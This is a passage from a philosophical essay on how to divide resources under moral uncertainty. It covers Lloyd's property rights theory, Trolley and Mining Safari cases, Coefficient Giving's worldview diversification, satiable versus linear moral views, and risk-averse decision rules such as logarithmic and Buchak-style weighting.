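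The theory also has to cover people who change their minds. Suppose one owner gives up resources this year in return for a promise of resources next year, and the person then loses most of her credence in that owner's view. Lloyd thinks the promise should lose most of its force, because nobody should be governed by "the dead hand of her past credences". So before each decision, the person should work out what the owners would have agreed if she had always had her present credences and her present evidence about facts.

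This has the odd effect of shrinking an insurance payout because the insured event has happened. In another of Lloyd's examples, two owners have 50 units each to spend now, and there is a 20% chance that each will receive 50 more later. One owner fears what the other would do with the later money. She spends her first 50 units as the other prefers, and in exchange the other promises to spend about 25 units of any later money as she prefers. If the money arrives, Lloyd replaces this deal with the one they would have made had they known it was coming, which is a promise of only about 5 units. The first owner has still given up her 50 units but gets only a fifth of what she was promised. Lloyd accepts this, since he thinks she should not profit from the person's earlier ignorance. But a civilisation that used these terms for bargains between its moral views could not rely on the bargains for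 long-term protection. It could also follow the rule about credences only while it could still move resources from one view to another.

### Trolley and other choices that cannot be divided

Many moral choices don't involve resources that can be divided. In Trolley, a runaway trolley is about to kill two strangers. A bystander could stop it by pushing George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path, which would kill him. She has 10% credence in a view on which she should push him and 90% in a view that forbids it.

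She cannot apply proportionality here, because she cannot push George with one-tenth of her effort. A compromise doesn't help either. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that she could dangle George's legs over the track, so that he survives and only one stranger dies. On the view that forbids pushing, this would still fully violate George's rights.

Lloyd's solution is a lottery in which each owner gets a ticket with a chance of winning equal to the person's credence in that owner's view. The winner decides. Before the draw, the owners can trade tickets or agree on what each will do if she wins. In Trolley they have nothing to agree on, so the lottery gives a 10% chance that the bystander should kill a man, although she is 90% confident that killing him is wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that one of them finds this kind of randomising plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

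They also suggest using the lottery only as a model. The bystander would work out which option is most likely to win, given any agreements between the owners, and then choose it without a draw, so George lives. But when the owners can't agree, this means choosing the option with the most credence. If the civilisation in the three-view case had to give all its resources to a single view, it would choose the linear view, as would someone following My Favorite Theory. The lottery at least gives the other views a chance, though its result is just as one-sided.

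Randomising works much better for many small choices. Lloyd recommends a separate draw for each indivisible unit, so that the split gets closer to proportional as the number of units grows. A view with 20% credence will usually get between 16 and 24 of 100 units, but if there is only one unit, it gets nothing 80% of the time. Proportionality therefore offers least protection in large, one-off decisions, such as whether digital minds should have full legal rights.

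### Mining Safari and the worst option for everyone

Splitting resources in proportion to credence can also lead to an outcome that every view ranks last. In Mining Safari, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in Shaft A and 20 canaries in Shaft B. A rescuer with a pile of bricks can block one shaft, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If she blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. If she splits the bricks to partly block both, the water washes them into the shafts and every animal dies.

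She splits her credence equally between Peter Singer's utilitarianism, under which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view, under which it counts a quarter as much.

| Option | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Kaczmarek and colleagues give these values. Six giraffes and twelve canaries should come to 18 and 9, but their argument works with either pair of numbers.

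A rescuer who applied proportionality literally would put half the bricks in Shaft B, following Singer's view, and half in Shaft A, following Kagan's, and all the animals would die. The rule fails because it divides the bricks by each view's recommendation separately, without accounting for their combined effect.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the rescuer should treat this as a choice between four options rather than a division of bricks. Under the lottery, each owner has a 50% chance of choosing which shaft to block, which gives an expected value of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so both owners would agree to it in advance, and the rescuer should do that.

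This answer is sensible, but it requires a significant change to the original principle. The bricks are perfectly divisible, so the rescuer can't tell that she shouldn't divide them until she looks at the result. Similarly, a civilisation could end up funding two projects that undo each other's work, so it has to check how the shares will interact before dividing anything, which proportionality alone doesn't require.

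### Ignoring what is at stake

Another objection is that property rights theory ignores the size of the stakes. Suppose a person has 50% credence in each of two views, then replaces one with an amplified version on which everything matters a hundred times as much. If she averages across views, she will now follow the amplified view far more often, but under property rights theory her decisions stay the same.

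Lloyd replies that no one can compare stakes across moral views. He takes a policy discussed by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, which quadruples the population and halves average happiness, and assumes a starting population of 6 billion. If a unit of average happiness counts the same as a unit of total happiness, the policy matters 12 billion times as much on a view based on total happiness as on one based on average happiness, which he finds implausible. He argues that giving average happiness a much higher value creates the reverse problem for other policies, such as one that adds a billion people and lowers average happiness by 0.1%.

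Lloyd's example is less damaging than it looks. At a rate of 12 billion to 1, the larger policy matters equally on both views. The smaller one, which starts from 6 billion people, then matters about 80 times as much on the total view as on the average view. That doesn't seem absurd for a policy that adds a billion people while barely lowering the average. The example may show that exchange rates are hard to choose, but Lloyd needs to show that they don't exist. He also mentions, but doesn't develop, a version of his theory that is sensitive to such comparisons.

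The theory is already sensitive to stakes in a limited way, because owners can trade influence over different decisions. In Lloyd's example, a person with 50% credence in each of two views has 100 units to spend now and another 100 later. The first decision matters more on one view and the second matters more on the other. If the owners split both sums equally, the outcome is worth 750 on each view, but if each controls the decision that matters more on her own view, it is worth 1,100 on each. Each owner can see that she gains without measuring both views on a common scale. But an owner can gain influence over one decision only by giving it up elsewhere, so a view on which every decision matters more gets no extra influence overall.

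Under proportionality, a view's starting share doesn't depend on its stakes, which is an advantage for someone worried about fanaticism. The suffering-focused view with 0.1% credence starts with only 0.1% of the resources, whereas it could receive 99% under averaging. The drawback is that a view on which a mistake would be horrific starts with the same share as an equally credible view on which it would be a minor disappointment.

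### Worldview diversification

Kaczmarek and colleagues claim that philanthropists already use something like proportionality to distribute billions of dollars. Their example is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded for years mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and reported then that it had given more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving 2025). Its approach is "worldview diversification", which means putting significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. A worldview here combines moral views with beliefs about facts and about how to weigh evidence.

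One of its founders, Karnofsky, showed in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) how much a choice between worldviews can matter. He cited estimates that $100 given to the best global health charity prevented the loss of about one year of human life, while campaigns against battery cages achieved the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. The campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life is worth as much as a year of a human's, and no good if hens don't suffer in a way that matters. The charity and the campaigns are unlikely to do similar amounts of good per dollar, so a funder who supports both can be fairly sure that much of the money is doing far less than it could.

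Karnofsky nevertheless favoured diversifying, partly because of diminishing returns. He guessed that in some causes, ten times the funding would achieve only twice as much. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others. Spending ten budgets on the best worldview gains 2 × 5 = 10 units of value, while spending one budget on each gains 5 + 9 = 14. He also argued that if people with different values didn't yet know which of them would become rich, they would agree that whoever did should support everyone's most important causes. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to share the winnings. Karnofsky also thought that staff with experience in many causes could redirect money quickly if the organisation changed its mind.

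None of these reasons implies that each moral view's share of resources should equal one's credence in it. Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness would accept the argument from diminishing returns, and the agreement between strangers would still hold even if each were certain of her own values.

The early budgets did not follow credences either. In 2016, according to Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy funded each cause until returns diminished strongly or the money could clearly do more elsewhere, and roughly compared grants with giving cash to poor people. By 2018 it was planning to divide its capital into "buckets", one for each worldview, and Good Ventures described imagining each bucket as a different person with different values. This is close to Lloyd's imaginary owners, and Lloyd acknowledges that Karnofsky's posts had sketched some of the same ideas. Open Philanthropy expected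 to recommend at least 50% of all capital for buckets concerned with the long-term future and, partly for practical reasons, at least $50 million a year for policy work.

Coefficient Giving's current explanation, *Worldview Diversification*, is closer to proportional allocation. It names four worldviews, which respectively prioritise global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals as well as humans. Its main argument is that these worldviews may have no common scale, so Coefficient Giving generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each one. It does not claim to use a precise formula, and it accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard.

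Cost-effectiveness still affects particular budgets. Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for 2026 for opportunities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving based the decision partly on a new estimate of how cost-effective GiveWell's recommendations are. Coefficient Giving's record shows that a large funder can work with rough shares for many years, but it is poor evidence for splitting resources in proportion to credence, because credence is only one of several things that determine the shares.

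### One donor's split and the world's split

Karnofsky did not recommend worldview diversification to an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. Such donations are too small to exhaust the best opportunities in any cause, and several other benefits of diversifying, such as developing staff, apply only to large organisations. Coefficient Giving still thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on one area.

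A small donor who cares about how the whole world's resources are divided may have another reason to concentrate. Suppose her credences are those of the three-view case and she wants the world's spending to match them. In this example, with invented numbers, everyone else spends 550 units as the linear view recommends, 430 as the satiable view does and 10 as the suffering-focused view does. She has 10 units.

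| | Linear | Satiable | Suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her ideal for the world's 1,000 units | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| World total if she splits her 10 units 50/30/20 | 555 | 433 | 12 |
| World total if she gives all 10 to the suffering-focused view | 550 | 430 | 20 |

Splitting her money makes little difference to the neglected suffering-focused view and adds to the two views that already have too much. If she wants the world's resources to be diversified, she should give everything to the suffering-focused view, even though she finds it least likely. Proportionality, as Kaczmarek and colleagues state it, applies to her own resources, so it requires her to split them anyway.

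If thousands of donors followed her reasoning without coordinating, they could send the neglected view far more than 200 units. She also has to decide which spending to count toward the total, because a view that her city neglects may be well funded elsewhere, and one neglected today may have received most of the spending in earlier centuries.

A very large funder can't rely on others to fill the gaps it leaves. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* describes Coefficient Giving as the predominant or only funder in some of its fields, so the way it divides its money there is close to the way the world does. An authority that allocates all of a civilisation's resources is the only funder in every field. If it gave all 1,000 units to the suffering-focused view, that view would no longer be neglected, but the linear and satiable views would get nothing.

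## What a share is worth to different moral views

The loss from splitting resources among moral views depends on how value grows with resources. If half the resources produce half the value, a civilisation that gives a view half of everything loses half of what it could have achieved on that view, which supports the objection that splitting guarantees a mediocre result whichever view is correct. If 1% of the resources produces nearly all the value, the same split loses almost nothing.

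### Three linear views

Suppose first that the civilisation has credences of 50%, 30% and 20% in three views that are all linear and indifferent to one another. On each view, the value of the world equals that view's share of the resources, and what happens with the other shares is worth nothing.

| Division | Value on the 50% view | Value on the 30% view | Value on the 20% view | Average, weighted by credence |
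|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the favourite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50/30/20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Equal thirds | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The average for the credence-proportional split is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Each credence is squared because it is both the probability that the view is correct and the size of its share. This sum of squares cannot exceed the largest credence, so with views of this kind a proportional split never has a higher average than giving everything to the most credible view. The two averages match only when all the views are equally credible.

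In return for the lower average, the civilisation is guaranteed a result of at least 0.2, whereas backing the favourite leaves a 50% chance of nothing. Someone who is averse to moral risk might accept that exchange, but equal thirds would guarantee her 0.33. The 50/30/20 split is also far from being excellent on every view, since it only just counts as mostly-great on the first and falls well short on the others. So the charge is correct for linear views.

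Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to think that a rival's projects are worth almost nothing on a linear view, which treats the value of the world as the sum of the values of separate parcels of resources. On such a view, there is some most efficient way to arrange a parcel, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. They expect value per unit of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are worth far more than almost all the others. If so, someone following a different view is very unlikely to hit on one of the best uses by accident.

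Part of their evidence is a survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences. More than half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. This is weak evidence about what minds of the far future could experience, but the charge doesn't depend on it. If each view's projects were worth 10% as much on the other views as on its own, splitting the resources would average 0.44 and backing the favourite view would average 0.55.

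### When 1% is enough

The three-view case replaces the second linear view with a satiable one, which changes the result. Since the satiable view needs only 1% of the resources, the civilisation can cut that view's share from 30% to 1% and move the other 29 percentage points elsewhere without any loss on that view. The next table sets the harm weight w to 0 for now, so that the linear and suffering-focused views are indifferent to each other.

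| Linear / satiable / suffering-focused share | Value on the linear view | Value on the satiable view | Value on the suffering-focused view | Average with w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 79 / 1 / 20 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

A single satiable view is enough to give even the untrimmed split a higher average than backing the favourite. The split also still has the higher guarantee, at 0.2. Trimming the satiable view's share raises the average further without lowering the guarantee.

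With w back at 3, the result depends on which view gets the freed resources. Giving all 29 points to the linear view would lower the value on the suffering-focused view from −1.3 to −2.17. Giving them to the suffering-focused view instead would raise that value to −1.01 and leave the value on the linear view at 0.5, so the result would be no worse on any view.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives an example on a much larger scale. Most people in a future society hold fairly common-sense moral views, on which a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value. A smaller group accepts total utilitarianism, on which more happy lives are always better. The first group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the second fills all the other accessible galaxies with the lives it thinks best. About 20 billion galaxies are accessible,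 so the total utilitarians give up about one 20-billionth of them. Each group gets a future it considers very close to the best possible.

This works only because the first group doesn't object to what happens outside the Milky Way. Someone who thought the other galaxies should stay untouched wilderness would consider the arrangement a disaster, however well people lived at home.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) make a similar point. They consider an economy so large that 5% of it would give every human being $40,000 a year, together with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. The world economy would have to grow to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. They also imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its GDP could give everyone in the world an excellent life. It might matter little whether that state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%,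 but it would matter enormously that it gave something. Similarly, almost all of the possible loss to a satiable view comes from giving it no share.

On some views between the linear and satiable extremes, value keeps growing with resources, but more and more slowly. The article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses a logarithmic scale to argue that rivals have less reason to fight if they expect great abundance. On this scale, every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. In the article's example, two parties share a stock of resources that then grows a thousandfold. If they start with equal halves, the gains are as follows.

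| Share of the enlarged stock | Gain, as a fraction of the gain from holding all of it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 39% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

On this logarithmic scale, a party does well with a modest share, but 1% leaves it far from satisfied. The article warns that the logarithm may describe people badly over such a range, because most would care much more about doubling an ordinary income than a vast fortune.

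### Which views are satiable

A moral view is bounded if it sets an upper limit on how valuable any possible world could be, and unbounded otherwise. One reason to accept a bound is that linear views can seem fanatical. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, on a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise extinction is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system.

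A moral view is satiable only if a small share of resources can bring it close to its upper bound on value. A bounded view may not be satiable, because its bound may be too high. If all the resources within a civilisation's reach would take it only a thousandth of the way to the bound, value would rise almost linearly with resources over that whole range.

The introductory article *Population Ethics* describes five main theories, which differ in this respect. The total view and critical-level views add up wellbeing without limit, so they are linear for present purposes. On person-affecting views, there is no reason to add happy lives to the world for their own sake. These views are more likely to be satiable, because a rich civilisation might need only a small fraction of its resources to look after everyone who already exists.

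The average view is hard to satiate in a divided civilisation. A handful of superb lives would have a very high average on their own, but the average includes everyone else's lives too. Suppose a civilisation uses 1% of its resources as the average view recommends, creating 100 lives with a wellbeing of 10 each, and the other 99% to create 9,900 lives with a wellbeing of 2 each. The overall average is 2.08, so the 1% has hardly raised it. Variable-value theories, the last of the five, resemble the total view when populations are small and the average view when they are large.

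Personal wishes can also be less satiable than they seem. Many people today would be content with security, health and a pleasant home, which a rich civilisation could provide with a small fraction of its resources. But Forethought notes that someone who has all of that may have other preferences that are linear. She might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. The civilisation could wrongly conclude from her modest wishes today that a small share would always be enough for her.

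### Bounds on the whole universe

It also matters what the bound applies to. The most natural bounded view, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill, caps the value of the universe as a whole. But the universe may be vastly larger than the part we can observe, or even infinite, and it probably contains many other civilisations. Humanity would then make only a tiny difference to the total, and because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a tiny interval, the view would be nearly linear over the range humanity can affect.

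Suppose, for example, that the value of the universe is G / (G + 100), where G is the total number of units of good in it. The value approaches 1 as G grows but never reaches it. Humanity's resources can produce 10,000 units. The table compares an otherwise empty universe with one in which other civilisations have already produced a million units.

| Share of humanity's resources used well | Fraction of humanity's possible contribution, empty universe | Same fraction, with a million units elsewhere |
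|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 50.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the same formula, the view is close to satiable in the empty universe but practically linear in the crowded one. A small share in the crowded universe therefore achieves very little of what humanity could contribute.

Population ethics provides a more surprising version of this result. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that when the population unaffected by our choices is large enough, many theories that don't simply add up the value of lives start to behave like theories that do. The average view, for example, comes to agree with a critical-level view. Suppose a million people elsewhere have an average wellbeing of 5. Creating 100 people with a wellbeing of 8 raises the overall average by about 0.0003, and creating 200 raises it by about 0.0006. Creating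 twice as many people does almost exactly twice as much good, and a new life raises the average only if its wellbeing is above 5, so 5 acts as the critical level.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter in practice. Whether they are depends on facts about the universe, but the possibility should make us less confident that a view is satiable just because it is bounded. However, a large background population also lowers the stakes. In the example's crowded universe, everything humanity could do would raise the value by only about a millionth. Someone who averages across views without rescaling them would largely ignore such a view, but a credence-proportional split would still give it a full share.

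A bound on value can remain low enough to matter if it applies to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can rank an option higher even when it is clearly worse for the universe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Option A adds 5 in either case. Option B adds 16 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 4 if it is worth 10. The universe is equally likely to be worth 5 or 15 under A, and 6 or 16 under B, so B seems plainly better. But if humanity's contribution can't count for more than 5, A scores 5 and B scores only 0.5, the average of 5 and −4.

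This is a serious objection to using such a view as a theory of what makes the universe better. It is weaker against someone who never claimed to have such a theory and mainly wants her own community, or humanity, to flourish.

### Adding goods and bads separately or jointly

A view can be hard to satisfy even if it sets a low limit on humanity's contribution, because most futures contain some bad things as well as good ones. Separate aggregation applies a flattening curve to the total goods and to the total bads, then subtracts the second result from the first. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods first, then applies the curve once to the difference.

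Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of goods and 1 unit of bads to one with 5 units of goods and no bads. For example, suppose the curve turns x units into x / (x + 1), for both goods and bads.

| Method | 10 goods and 1 bad | 5 goods and no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Joint | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The two methods rank the two futures differently. Under separate aggregation, further units of goods add little because their curve has flattened, but the first unit of bads counts for more because it falls on the steep part of its own curve.

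On a cosmic scale, this means that a tiny quantity of bads can stop a future from being mostly-great. Suppose that goods and bads count symmetrically, and that a common-sense utopia around a single star is more than halfway to the upper bound. One star system's worth of bads is then more than halfway to the lower bound. If a civilisation spreads across all 10²² stars in the affectable universe and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bads, it produces one star system's worth of them. Even if its goods are almost at their upper bound of 1, the bads subtract more than 0.5, so the future is not mostly-great.

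One part in 10²² of global wealth, using Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure of $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. (They say less than a ten-millionth of a cent, but apparently mean of a dollar.) The proportion depends on how low the bound is. If it took a million star systems of common-sense utopia to get halfway to the bound, the view would tolerate a million times as many bads, but a single common-sense utopia would no longer be close to mostly-great.

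Symmetry is also a generous assumption. If bads had a lower bound, separate aggregation would count adding any amount of suffering to a world near that bound as an improvement, so long as a small amount of good came with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that conclusion totally wrong, so they prefer versions with no meaningful lower bound. On those versions, an even smaller quantity of bads would outweigh all the goods.

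Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that MacAskill wrote from joint work with Christian Tarsney, presents a view with some of the same features, on which near-duplicates of an experience add less and less value. The view is meant to avoid the conclusion that the best future consists of endless copies of whichever life is most efficient. Positive and negative wellbeing have separate totals, which count symmetrically by default. On this view, a share's value depends on what it contains, since a thousand kinds of joy are worth more than the same amount of one kind. Whether a small share could bring the world close to the bound on value depends on how many kinds of good experience are possible, which nobody knows.

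A view that aggregates goods and bads separately is harder to satisfy with a small share of resources. The share may be enough to supply the goods, but the civilisation also has to keep bads out of everyone else's share. The satiable view in the three-view case avoids this problem by stipulation, because its value depends only on x_S. If it also counted bads elsewhere, and counted them separately from goods, giving it 1% could be almost useless without strict limits on how the other 99% was used.

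Under joint aggregation, a future can much more easily be close to the upper bound despite containing a substantial minority of bads, provided the goods outweigh them by enough. But Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of bads were exactly offset by a larger number of galaxies of goods, the whole would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make this future mostly-great. They also note that if bads have no lower bound, a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, so such a view may favour extinction.

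They conclude that the only views that are easy to satisfy are a narrow and rather implausible group that put a low bound on humanity's own contribution and aggregate goods and bads jointly. Their objections are good reasons to have less credence in satiable views, but even a little credence can justify giving such views a small share. Suppose a civilisation has 98% credence in the linear view and 2% in the satiable one, and accepts the scale on which each view's best division scores 1. Giving 1% of its resources to the satiable view adds 0.02 to the average score and subtracts slightly less than 0.01. Forethought similarly recommends giving at least a small fraction of all resources to easily satiable views.

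### Several questions at once

The linear view is better understood as a family of views, though it has so far counted as one. Forethought points out that two people could both accept classical utilitarianism and still disagree about what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. On a linear view, a wrong answer to any of these questions could lose most of the value. The 50% that the civilisation reserves for the linear view may therefore have to be divided again.

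Suppose a use of resources is worth nothing unless it reflects the right answers to five yes-or-no questions, and the civilisation has no idea which answers are right. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of answers, so if the civilisation splits its resources equally among them, only 1/32, or about 3%, will do any good. If it instead commits everything to one guess, the average is the same, but it has a 31 in 32 chance of achieving nothing. Splitting removes the gamble but secures very little. With ten questions there would be 1,024 combinations, and an equal split would secure less than 0.1%.

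Better evidence makes splitting look worse compared with backing the favourite. If the civilisation is 80% confident of its answer to each of the five questions, and the questions are independent, its favourite combination has a credence of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Backing that combination therefore yields about 33% of the best result on average, while a credence-proportional split yields (0.8² + 0.2²)⁵, or about 15%. The split guarantees only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, which is what it yields if all five favoured answers are wrong.

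These figures assume that one wrong answer ruins everything. If each right answer instead contributed a fifth of the value, an equal split across the 32 combinations would be worth exactly 0.5 whatever the truth, because half of its answers would be right. A single guess would also average 0.5, but could be worth anywhere from 0 to 1. Whether goods add or multiply therefore matters as much for hedging as for the chance of a great future.

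Dilution is also much less severe for satiable views. If each of the 32 combinations needs only 1% of the resources to reach its full value, the civilisation can satisfy all of them with 32%. Seven questions make 128 combinations, too many for each to get 1%, but an equal split would still achieve 78% of the maximum on every one. With ten questions, that figure falls to about 10%.

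## Risk aversion about moral value

When two views are linear and spending on one has no value according to the other, dividing resources between them lowers the average result but raises the worst one. A person who accepts this trade-off is morally risk averse, meaning she prefers a surer, moderate amount of moral value to a gamble with a higher average.

Reducing variance can't be her whole reason. If the civilisation in the three-view case left all its resources unused, the result would be worth 0 on every view, so there would be no variance. Lower variance is attractive only if the average doesn't fall too far, so she has to decide how much average value she would give up for it.

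### Diminishing value, risk aversion and unknown probabilities

Splitting can also come from diminishing value, which is easy to confuse with moral risk aversion. On some moral views, resources achieve less and less as more are spent, and someone certain of such a view would still think the last tenth less important than the first. Moral risk aversion is an attitude towards uncertainty about which view is right. A morally risk-averse person may split her resources even if all the views she is torn between are linear, meaning that each unit of resources achieves as much as the one before. If she became certain of one of them, she would give it everything.

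Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, illustrate it with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions, whichever colour wins. A morally uncertain person might split her resources for a similar reason, because she can't tell whether her credence in a view should be 50% or 70%. If she could settle on an exact figure, she would lose this reason for splitting, but any risk aversion she had would remain.

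The phrase "expected utility" adds to the confusion because, as Baker points out, it names two different theories. Under expected value theory, a person should maximise the average amount of whatever she is pursuing. If she is pursuing dollars, she must prefer a coin toss for $100 or nothing to a guaranteed $49. Under orthodox expected utility theory, she can first convert dollars into utilities, using any function that rises with the number of dollars. If the function flattens out, she may prefer the $49. The flattening need not mean that she cares less about each additional dollar, since it can represent her attitude to risk instead.

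In its original form, maximising expected choiceworthiness is expected value theory applied to moral value. A risk-averse version would give each additional unit of value less weight before averaging, and how quickly that weight fell would determine how far to diversify.

### Two linear views at 60% and 40%

Suppose a civilisation has 60% credence in one linear view and 40% in another. Neither view values resources given to the other, and each view's value equals its share of the resources. If the 60% view gets a share x, the average value, weighted by credence, is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x. This is highest when x is 1, so a risk-neutral civilisation gives everything to the 60% view.

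A civilisation that takes the square root of each value first will instead maximise 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x). At the best division, moving a tiny amount of resources from one view to the other does not change this total, so 0.3/√x = 0.2/√(1 − x). Rearranging gives x/(1 − x) = 9/4, so the 60% view gets 9/13 of the resources, or about 69%.

With logarithms, the civilisation maximises 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x). The maximum is where 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), so x = 0.6.

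| Attitude to risk | Share of the 60% view | Average value | Standard deviation | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 100% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Square root | 69% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Logarithm | 60% | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Buchak's rule with p² | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row uses a different kind of risk aversion, explained below.

The logarithmic result holds for any number of linear, mutually indifferent views. Let the credences be p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and the shares x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with both lists adding up to 1. The civilisation maximises

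p₁ ln x₁ + p₂ ln x₂ + … + pₙ ln xₙ

A small extra amount of resources for view i raises this total by pᵢ/xᵢ per unit. If that ratio were higher for one view than for another, moving resources from the second view to the first would raise the total. At the best division, the ratio must therefore be the same number, c, for every view, so pᵢ = c × xᵢ. The credences and the resource shares each sum to 1, so c = 1 and xᵢ = pᵢ, which is the credence-proportional split.

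This supports proportionality without relying on intuitions about Jane's fortune, but it requires one exact degree of risk aversion. Replacing the logarithm with −1/x, which is more risk averse, gives the 60% view 55% of the resources. As risk aversion increases further, that view's share approaches half.

A gambler who repeatedly bets all her money on horse races, and wants it to grow as fast as possible in the long run, has good reason to value money logarithmically, and so should divide it among the horses in proportion to their chances of winning. But that reason depends on her betting on many separate races, and Lloyd argues that moral errors don't even out over many decisions.

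### What is special about logarithms

One clear advantage of the logarithmic rule is that it needs no exchange rate between the views. Suppose we multiply all the 40% view's values by four. Under the square-root rule, the 60% view's share falls from 69% to 36%. Under the logarithmic rule, the best division stays at 60/40 because the multiplication only adds a constant, as ln(4y) = ln 4 + ln y.

That matters if moral views have no common scale. In *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), Ittay Nissan-Rozen presents a counterexample to maximising expected moral value. He argues that the rule fails because it relies on comparing value between moral theories, which he thinks is meaningless. If he is right about the cause, taking square roots before averaging won't help, because the square-root rule, unlike the logarithmic rule, relies on the same comparisons.

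Like normalising by variance, the rule avoids fanaticism but ignores real differences in stakes. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the rule also requires giving something to every view with any credence, however absurd. The logarithm is undefined for negative values, so the rule is awkward to apply to views that count other views' projects as harmful.

### Buchak's rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak represents risk aversion differently. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, leaves the values as they are and changes how much weight they receive. For an option with three possible values, u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the formula is

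REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The calculation starts with the worst value, which the person is sure to reach. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. The risk function r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a probability of one half counts for only a quarter of its size, so a fair coin toss for 10 or nothing is worth 2.5 instead of 5.

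Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives an example that separates risk aversion from diminishing value. Sheila, a birdwatcher, can visit one reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species. At another, she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks these equally likely. Each new species gives her as much pleasure as the last. The gamble averages 50 species, but it seems reasonable for Sheila to choose the certain 49. Buchak's theory permits this choice if r(0.5) is below 0.49.

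A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Longtermism risk and extinction* points out that other explanations are possible, because seeing no birds might itself affect how Sheila feels. If so, the empty reserve is worse than the example says, and the ordinary average may already favour the 49. This is a fair point about Sheila, but it does not help justify moral risk aversion in a civilisation, which may never find out that it backed the wrong view.

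Now take the two linear views again, with r(p) = p². If the 60% view gets at least half the resources, the guaranteed value is 1 − x, and there is a 60% chance of an improvement of 2x − 1. The risk-weighted value is therefore

(1 − x) + 0.36 × (2x − 1) = 0.64 − 0.28x

This falls as x rises, so the 60% view should not get more than half. Below half, the corresponding formula is 0.16 + 0.68x, which rises with x, so the best division is 50/50.

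Under Buchak's rule, 60/40 is never the single best division here, whatever the degree of risk aversion. Each formula is linear in the share given to the 60% view, so the best share is 50% if r(0.6) is below one half and 100% if it is above. If r(0.6) is exactly one half, every share from 50% to 100% is equally good. For risk functions of the form pᵏ, this happens when k is about 1.36.

### Risk aversion in the three-view case

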